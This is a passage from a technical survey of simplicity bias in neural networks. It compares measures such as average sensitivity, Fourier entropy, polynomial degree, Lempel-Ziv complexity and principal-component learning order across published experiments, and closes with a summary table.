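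Low sensitivity does not imply few linear pieces. The parity of two bits in a string has an average sensitivity of 2, however long the string is, but computing it takes more than one flat boundary. The majority of 1,000 bits takes only one, although its average sensitivity is about 25.

### From low sensitivity to short descriptions

A function that depends on only k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) describes a theorem of Friedgut as a kind of converse. For any ε, a function with average sensitivity I agrees with some function that depends on at most 2^(cI/ε) bits on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where c is a constant.

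This gives a short approximate description of the function, which names the k relevant inputs in about k log₂ n bits and then gives their truth table in 2ᵏ bits. If I and ε stay fixed while n grows, k stays fixed too, so the description's length grows only like log n instead of 2ⁿ.

In practice the bound is very weak. With I = 2, ε = 10% and c = 1, it allows about a million relevant bits, whose truth table would have 2 to the power of a million entries. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) notes that such results become trivial once the average sensitivity is about 100 log n. No one can improve the bound for all functions, because Friedgut constructed examples that need this many bits. For threshold functions, *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) reduces the number of bits to I² times a power of 1/ε.

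*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* compares the theorem with the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens, using average slopes to measure influence. According to the paper, the theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens that each have at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas the models had only 5 to 10. The limit of 1,024 is longer than the sequences, and at most ten tokens can have a tenth each, so the lower figure is the informative one. Five such tokens account for at least half of the total influence. The other tokens still had some influence, so none of the models depended solely on a few tokens.

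A stronger link between sensitivity and description length is still a conjecture. The squared coefficients can be treated as probabilities. Their entropy H is roughly the number of bits needed to name a parity drawn at random with those probabilities. For the majority of three bits, four parities are equally likely, so H is 2. Friedgut and Kalai conjectured in 1996 that H is at most cI, where I is the average sensitivity and c is a constant. If they are right, about 2^(cI/ε) parities are enough to capture all but a share ε of the weight of any function, and a list of those parities with their coefficients would approximately describe the function without a truth table.

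Paraashar and Saurabh (2026), in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations*, still treat the conjecture as open in general. In the closest general result they list, Kelman and others count a parity of s bits as s · log(s + 1) instead of s. Paraashar and Saurabh prove that if a randomized procedure can compute the function by querying the parities of q sets of bits, with an error rate of at most one third on every input, then H is at most a constant times q.

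*Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for threshold functions, with a constant below 8.937. The proof also covers functions with m cut-offs on one weighted sum, where the constant grows only like log m. These constants are too large to be informative for short strings. Since H cannot exceed n, the bound for majority rules out values of H only when n is above about 50.

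The converses of these results are false. Parity has a short program, and its H is zero because its Fourier expansion has a single term, yet its sensitivity is maximal.

### Seven functions of seven bits

The table compares the measures on functions of seven bits. "Linear pieces" is the fewest cut-offs needed to compute the function from a single weighted sum of the bits. "Description length" is the number of bits needed to specify the function in a code that already has names for AND, majority and parity. Description lengths could be very different in another code.

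| Function | Average sensitivity | Linear pieces | Bits used | Directions used | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AND | 0.11 | 1 | 7 | 1 | name only |
| Majority | 2.19 | 1 | 7 | 1 | name only |
| Threshold function with random weights | 1.61 expected | 1 | up to 7 | 1 | about 33 |
| Random function of three bits | 1.5 expected | at most 3 | up to 3 | 1 | about 13 |
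| Parity | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | name only |
| Random function of all seven bits | 3.5 expected | at least 18 in over 99% of cases | 7 | 1 | 128 |

Several of these entries take a short calculation:

- **Random threshold function:** if the weights and the cut-off all have the same normal distribution, each flip matters with probability (2/π) · arctan(1/√7), or 23%. There are about 8.4 billion threshold functions of seven bits, so 33 bits can identify any of them.
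- **Parity:** if one starts at the input with the lowest weighted sum and flips the bits one at a time, the sum rises and the output changes seven times. No choice of weights can therefore manage with fewer than seven cut-offs.
- **Random function of all seven bits:** weighted sums can put the 128 inputs in fewer than 2⁵³ different orders. Even with all these orders, 17 cut-offs produce less than 1% of the 2¹²⁸ functions.

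No two of the informative columns rank the functions the same way. Majority needs fewer linear pieces than most random functions of three bits but is more sensitive than most of them. Parity is twice as sensitive as a random function of all seven bits, but needs far fewer linear pieces and has a much shorter description. AND and majority have equally short descriptions and one linear piece each, but majority is 20 times as sensitive.

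The column for directions is the same in every row because any function of bits depends on only one direction. If the bits are again written as 0 and 1 and given the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, each of the 128 inputs has its own weighted sum, from 0 to 127, so any truth table is a function of that sum. Saying that a function of bits "depends on one direction" therefore excludes nothing unless we also limit how the function varies along that direction, such as by setting a maximum number of cut-offs.

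The same problem arises for any finite training set. Projecting the training images onto almost any direction gives each image a different value, so some function of that value alone fits all the labels. Evidence that a network relies on few directions therefore has to come from inputs outside the training set, such as mixtures of two images.

### The lowest degree that fits

When training data leave part of the input space out entirely, many functions of different degrees can fit them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which of these functions networks learn. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is 1 in every training example. On these examples x₁x₂ equals x₂, so every function of the form

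(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂

fits perfectly. On the unseen inputs, where x₁ is −1, the output is (1 − 2α)x₂. A network with α = 1 has learned the target, and one with α = 0 gets every unseen input wrong.

Abbe and colleagues predict α = 0. They rank functions by the squared weight on the highest degree, breaking ties by the weight on the next degree down. The minimum-degree interpolator is the lowest-ranked function that fits the data. A nonzero α puts weight on a parity of two bits, so the minimum-degree interpolator here is x₂. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores every input that stays fixed during training. If a function that fits the data uses such inputs, replacing them with their fixed values gives a function that still fits but ranks lower.

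For a network whose random hidden units stay fixed, Abbe and colleagues prove that training finds this function in the limit of many units and many inputs. With d inputs, a typical hidden unit has a squared correlation of about d⁻ᵏ with a parity of k bits, so the squared output weights must add up to about dᵏ to express that parity. With 100 inputs, this sum is about 100 for x₂ and about 10,000 for x₁x₂. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum, so it favors parities of fewer bits. This preference is weaker with ReLU units, for which parities of three and four bits need about the same sum.

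A standard transformer encoder, in which every position can collect information from every other, also learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned mixtures that kept some of the high-degree terms, and large learning rates could increase this share. In transformers where each position sees only earlier ones, the outcome depended on the location of the two bits. The table gives the average α over ten runs on strings of 16 bits:

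| Bits multiplied | Bit fixed at 1 | α without position embeddings | α with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Low degree and low average sensitivity make different predictions for this task. Average sensitivity can be extended to real-valued outputs as Σ |S| · c(S)², which equals (1 − α)² + 2α² for the functions above. This is smallest at α = ⅓, where the output on the unseen inputs is a third of its usual size. Most measured values of α are much closer to 0 than to ⅓, so these networks are closer to the function with the lowest degree than to the one with the lowest average sensitivity.

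The difference can be much larger. Take the parity of four bits, and train only on strings with at most two −1s. The minimum-degree interpolator is

3 − 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + (the sum of the six products of two bits).

The polynomial returns the right answer on every training string and has no terms above degree 2. But it returns 17 instead of 1 when all four bits are −1, and its average sensitivity under the formula is 28, compared with 4 for the parity. A preference for low degree can therefore select a function that is far more sensitive than the target and takes longer to describe.

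Abbe and colleagues use this case to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. The number of −1s in a string stands for the length of a problem. They trained a fully connected network on the parity of 15 bits, using only strings with at most a set number of −1s. The lower this maximum, the less of the full parity the network learned and the more it relied on parities of lower degree.

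They also used the bias to make parity easier to learn. They trained a network first on strings with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on up to 30. The network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, but failed with up to 100,000 examples in the usual random order. Each stage raises the lowest degree that fits by about one, so the network can build on the parities it has already learned.

The preference for low degree can disappear when the target uses every input. When one bit of a four-bit parity was fixed and the string had no irrelevant bits, a transformer came close to learning the full parity. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the lower-degree solution. Abbe and colleagues also cite work by Zhou and others, who trained transformers on the AND of all the input bits. These transformers did not learn the minimum-degree interpolator, and Zhou and others conjecture that the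 models learned the shortest program in a language modelled on the operations of a transformer. Abbe and colleagues regard such results as boundary cases, but suggest that for many reasoning tasks a preference for short descriptions would be more useful than one for low degree.

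## Studies that measure several kinds of simplicity at once

For most pairs of simplicity measures, one can construct functions that the two measures rank in opposite orders. Finding out how often this happens with the functions that networks compute in practice requires scoring the same networks with several measures.

### Random networks as small pictures

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues did this for networks with random weights. Each network took two numbers between −1 and 1 and returned one number. The researchers calculated its output at 64 × 64 evenly spaced points, which gives a greyscale picture of the function, and scored the picture in three ways:

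- **Fourier frequency:** they split the picture into waves and averaged the frequencies, weighting each by the size of its wave.
- **Polynomial order:** they did the same with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that oscillates faster as the order rises.
- **Lempel-Ziv complexity:** they rounded the outputs to ten levels between the lowest and the highest, read the picture column by column, and counted the entries in the dictionary that the compression method builds.

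Virtually all ReLU networks scored low on all three complexity measures, so the typical random ReLU network is simple, at least when it has two inputs. A bias toward individual simple functions would not guarantee that.

Neither extra layers nor larger weights changed this. If all the weights and biases of a ReLU unit grow tenfold, its output grows tenfold but keeps its shape. But complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size in networks that used tanh, Gaussian or sine units.

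Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity close to the minimum at any depth and with any activation function. Layer normalization made complexity almost independent of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width and the size of the biases had no effect. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from popular components and is not a general property of neural networks.

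For contrast, they built a network whose weights directly set the sizes of the waves in its output. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like white noise. After training on 40% of a photograph's pixels, it reproduced those perfectly but predicted the others essentially at random. It also failed when they used it to repeat Chiang and colleagues' experiment, in which networks found by random guessing generalized.

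### From random weights to trained networks

Teney and colleagues then tested whether the complexity of a random network predicts what the same architecture learns. In one task, the inputs are lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether their sum leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. For lists of two numbers, the label changes 6 times as the sum rises from 0 to 30 if M is 10, 8 times if M is 7, and 14 times if M is 4.

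ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only when M was 10. The researchers also trained tanh, Gaussian and sine networks in which a constant called the prefactor multiplied every unit's input. A larger prefactor makes random networks of these types more complex. With the right prefactor, some of the trained networks learned all three versions, and the best prefactor for Gaussian units rose as M fell.

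Changing a single number turns a program for one version into a program for another, so the three versions have nearly the same description length. The ReLU networks' failures therefore fit a bias toward low frequency or few linear pieces better than a bias toward short programs. Some activation functions failed with every prefactor, so Teney and colleagues concluded that matching the target's complexity helps but is not enough.

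The second task used handwritten digits next to a band of uniform grey (the "colour"). The network had to output a number proportional to the digit. The colour indicated the same number, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. With small prefactors, networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate prefactor.

Teney and colleagues explain the peak as the best match between the network's preferred complexity and that of the digits. The fall beyond it could also reflect difficulty in training, since a tanh unit with a very large input passes on almost no gradient. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average error, and they treat 50% as chance. But a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 72%, so the useful range of the scale is narrower than 50% to 100%.

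They also dispute the view in *How You Start Matters for Generalization* that high frequencies in the initial function cause high frequencies in the trained one, and argue that the architecture causes both. In a preliminary test, they trained ReLU networks on high-frequency sine waves and then on lower-frequency ones. The high frequencies remained in the output at first but disappeared with enough training, though they lasted longer in tanh networks.

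An experiment that randomly shuffled the trained weights within each layer suggests why. ReLU networks became simple again, whereas tanh networks kept some of the complexity they had gained. Complexity seems to depend on the exact arrangement of the weights in a ReLU network, and partly on their size in a tanh network.

### Activation functions learned from data

The following year, Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for an activation function suited to each data set. They defined each candidate by its values at about 50 points, with straight lines between them. An inner loop trained a network with the candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the candidate to lower the error on held-out data.

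For image classification, learned activation functions did little better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, the learned functions were irregular and made the networks clearly more accurate. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap.

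Teney and colleagues measured a network's complexity by adding up the changes in its output along straight lines between training examples. On the regression tasks, more complex networks were more accurate. Part of this link may follow from the measure itself, because a network that always predicts close to the average has both a small total change and a large error. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so the measure again didn't capture everything that affects generalization.

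### What the correlation between measures shows

The three scores in *Neural Redshift* correlate closely across random networks. Mingard and colleagues write that other complexity measures give results similar to Lempel-Ziv complexity on functions of seven bits, but they cite earlier work for this, including work by Valle Pérez and colleagues, so it is not a separate finding. Paren expects the measures to correlate except on carefully constructed functions but does not measure this. The evidence comes mainly from random networks with two continuous inputs or seven binary inputs, and in both cases the choice of functions could produce much of the correlation.

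For functions of bits, the likely cause is imbalance. One of the measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues compared with Lempel-Ziv complexity is entropy, which depends only on the share of inputs that give 1. A short calculation shows how far imbalance alone can make measures agree. Suppose a function of seven bits returns 1 on a set of inputs chosen at random:

| Inputs with output 1 (of 128) | Entropy (bits) | Expected average sensitivity | Bits needed to list those inputs |
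|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.86 | 77 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 3.53 | 124 |

These functions have no pattern, yet their entropy, average sensitivity and Lempel-Ziv complexity rise together. The measures no longer do so among balanced functions, which output 0 and 1 equally often. The function that returns the first input bit, parity and a typical random function all have an entropy of about 1, but parity has the highest average sensitivity and the random function has the highest Lempel-Ziv complexity. Random networks often compute unbalanced functions, so a strong correlation between the measures across a random sample is weak evidence that they agree on balanced functions.

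Imbalance matters less for the Lempel-Ziv score in *Neural Redshift*, because the ten levels always span the full range of a network's outputs. The measures in that paper probably agree because they all respond to smoothness. With more layers or larger weights, a tanh network's outputs change from smooth pictures to ones that resemble noise, and any measure that separates the two will rise as this happens. The measures could still disagree about two equally smooth pictures. Agreement between the Fourier and polynomial scores is also unsurprising, since Teney and colleagues call the polynomial score a minor variation of the Fourier score.

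A picture can be simple when measured by compressibility but complex when measured by frequency. A fine checkerboard has nearly the highest possible frequency but compresses very well. A single bright point on a dark background contains all frequencies equally, so its Fourier score is about the same as that of white noise, but its description is very short. Random networks of the usual kinds would hardly ever produce either picture.

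Using only two inputs also means that low-frequency functions have short descriptions. A function made of waves with frequencies up to 3 along each input takes at most 7² = 49 numbers to specify. With 20 inputs, the maximum is 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, so low frequency no longer guarantees a short description. Two inputs are also too few to test low rank, because no function of two inputs can depend on more than two directions.

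Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their scores miss visible differences between architectures, such as the distinctive patterns that different activation functions produce at the same level of complexity. A function that mixes very low and very high frequencies may also get the same average score as one with only medium frequencies. They checked that this did not happen in their random networks, but it could happen in trained networks.

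### Polynomial degree between training examples

The measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026 works with any number of inputs. They blend two training examples in varying proportions and fit Chebyshev polynomials to the network's output along the way. If c_k is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k, the effective degree is

Σ k · |c_k|,

averaged over many pairs of examples. For example, if the only nonzero coefficients are 0.5 for degree 1 and 0.1 for degree 5, the effective degree is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A normalized version divides by the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which gives 1.67. Doubling the output doubles the first value but not the second.

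Zhang and colleagues proved that restricting a polynomial to a line between two random data points almost never lowers its degree, which addresses the concern that looking only along lines could hide complexity. When they trained networks to reproduce polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5, the networks' effective degrees were 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92, in the same order as the polynomials' degrees.

Across 27 training set-ups for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, effective degree correlated more strongly with the generalization gap (the difference between training and test accuracy) than did the overall size of the weights or either of two versions of sharpness. Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For CLIP models trained further on ImageNet, effective degree still correlated positively with the gap, while both versions of sharpness correlated negatively.

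In this comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested effective degree only against measures that describe the weights or the loss around them. They did not compare it with function frequency, Lempel-Ziv complexity or sensitivity, so the results do not show whether it captures anything those measures miss. They describe measures based on Fourier waves as related but conceptually different. Also, even if a measure predicts generalization well, training may not tend to lower that measure.

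They also tracked effective degree during grokking on division modulo 97. The degree rose while the network memorized the training examples, peaked near the switch to the general rule, and then fell. The network was trained without weight decay and its weights kept growing, so a penalty on large weights cannot have caused the switch in this experiment.

The inputs on which a function is measured also matter. Adding effective degree to the loss as a penalty raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8% when the degree was measured on blends of real images. With blends of random-pixel images, accuracy was only 87.3%. The penalty changed almost nothing on Shah and colleagues' images of digits stacked on photographs. Accuracy fell to 48% when the digits were random, with or without the penalty. The network ignored the photographs even without it, so this test could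 not have shown a stronger preference for the digits.

### Learning order and the spread of the inputs

The order in which a network learns can also follow from the inputs alone, whatever the function. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied the principal components of the data, which are the directions in which the inputs vary most, next most, and so on. They proved that early in the training of a wide linear network with L layers, the share of the initial error in the weights that remains along component j after t steps is about

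(1 − μLd_j)ᵗ,

where μ is the step size and d_j is proportional to the variance of the inputs along that component. If the inputs vary ten times as widely along one component as along another, its d_j is 100 times as large. Suppose μLd_j is 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. After 44 steps, about 1% of the error remains along the first component and 96% along the second.

This rate does not depend on the labels. Hacohen and Weinshall call the effect of the inputs' spread the principal-component bias. Saxe and colleagues' solution for linear networks does not show this bias, because it assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions.

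They found signs of it in convolutional networks too. For each image of a cat or dog, they counted how many leading components a linear classifier needed to classify it correctly, and compared this number with how early and how consistently 100 networks learned the image. The correlation was −0.93, so networks tended to learn images sooner when fewer components were enough. On another data set, they reduced the test images to their leading components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the training data and then fell, whereas with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising.

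A more controlled test used images relabelled so that a linear boundary within the first 10, 50 or 500 components separated the classes perfectly. Networks learned fastest with 10 components and slowest with 500, whether or not the new labels resembled the real ones. All three tasks need only one linear piece, so the number of pieces cannot explain the difference in speed. But the rule for 10 components does have a shorter description, because it needs fewer weights.

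Spectral bias could also make networks learn images in a consistent order. Hacohen and Weinshall separated this effect from principal-component bias by removing each in turn. Linear networks cannot compute functions that oscillate, so spectral bias can have little effect on them, but they still learned images in a consistent order. Whitening the images, which rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the principal-component bias. After whitening, the consistent order largely disappeared in linear networks. In VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, it weakened much less overall, although the correlation between two groups of networks fell by half for the 20% of images learned fastest. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that the spread of the inputs matters most early in training and that other factors matter more later.

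They also used the classes of each image's nearest neighbours to estimate which images require high function frequency. If most of an image's neighbours belong to other classes, the boundary has to bend sharply around it. On images of small mammals, the share of neighbours from the same class had a correlation of 0.46 with early learning when they found neighbours by comparing raw pixels, and 0.85 when they used the network's last internal layer. The second figure is weaker evidence for spectral bias than it looks, because training pulls images of the same class together in that layer, so images the network has learned well tend to have neighbours of their own class.

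In very wide linear networks, the bias toward low frequencies and the bias toward leading principal components coincide if "frequency" refers to the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, because the spread of the inputs determines that kernel. In photographs, the leading principal components are also roughly the low image frequencies, so a bias toward coarse image content may come from the data rather than from a fixed property of the network.

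In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a version with the low image frequencies filtered out. The networks became most sensitive to the frequencies that were common in their training data, and this match was closer in networks that were deeper or trained with stronger weight decay.

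This prediction comes from a theory of linear convolutional networks. In a network with L layers and one channel, weight decay penalizes the response v to each image frequency by |v|^(2/L). With one layer, two responses of 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single response of 1 has a penalty of 1, so spreading the response across frequencies reduces the penalty. With four layers, the two responses have a total penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while the single response still has a penalty of 1, so concentrating the response on the most useful frequencies reduces the penalty.

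The ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* could therefore change with the training images even if the architecture stayed the same. Shah and colleagues' linear feature may have benefited from its larger variance in the same way.

### The main experiments side by side

The table's last column lists other properties that could explain each result. Some of them, such as signal strength, are not kinds of simplicity.

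| Experiment | Object | Measure | Stage | Rivals not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, linear feature and slabs | Feature | Linear pieces | End of training | Low frequency, input variance |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, wave patterns | Feature | Rank of its direction for the architecture | End of training | Early learning |
| Rahaman and colleagues, sum of sine waves | Part of the target | Function frequency | During training | Few linear pieces, small slopes |
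| Arora and colleagues, matrix completion | Product of the weight matrices | Effective rank | End of training | Short description |
| Huh and colleagues, networks of different depths | Last-layer representation | Effective rank | Random weights and end of training | Low sensitivity |
| Morwani and colleagues, mixed inputs | Input directions used | Number of directions that preserve predictions | End of training | Few linear pieces, wide margin |
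| De Palma and colleagues, bit flips | Whole function | Flips needed to change the output | Random weights and end of training | Low frequency, imbalance |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, random labels | Whole function | Average sensitivity | During and at end of training | Low frequency, short description |
| Vasudeva and colleagues, rare and common tokens | Rule used | Sensitivity to one token | End of training | Signal strength |
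| Peters and colleagues, flipped input bits | Whole function | Average sensitivity | End of training | Low frequency |
| Valle Pérez and colleagues, functions of seven bits | Whole function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Random weights | Low sensitivity, imbalance |
| Mingard and colleagues, SGD and random sampling | Labels of 100 test images | Probability under random weights | End of training | All notions, since the match itself does not depend on simplicity |
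| Mingard and colleagues, tanh networks | Whole function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Random weights and end of training | Low sensitivity, low frequency |
| Marty and colleagues, digits with colours and watermarks | Feature | Description length estimated by training networks | End of training | Learnable from few examples |
| Arpit and colleagues, partly random labels | Whole function | Share of data points near a boundary | During training | Patterns shared by many examples |
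| Nakkiran and colleagues, comparison with linear classifiers | Whole function | Information that a linear classifier explains | During training | Low-order statistics, input variance |
| Refinetti and colleagues, imitation images | Statistics of the data | Order of the statistics | During training | Low polynomial degree |
| Hermann and colleagues, enlarged shortcut | Feature | Availability, set by its size in the input | End of training | Early learning |
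| Paren, noisy parities | Feature | Length of the bit string | End of training | Low sensitivity, short description, few linear pieces |
| Abbe and colleagues, one bit fixed in training | Whole function | Degree | End of training | Few bits used, short description |
| Teney and colleagues, pictures of random networks | Whole function | Frequency, polynomial order, Lempel-Ziv complexity | Random weights | Low sensitivity, smoothness in general |
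| Hacohen and Weinshall, order of learning images | Training and test examples | Principal components needed | During training | Low image frequency |
| Zhang and colleagues, blends of examples | Function between examples | Effective degree | During and at end of training | Low frequency, small slopes |
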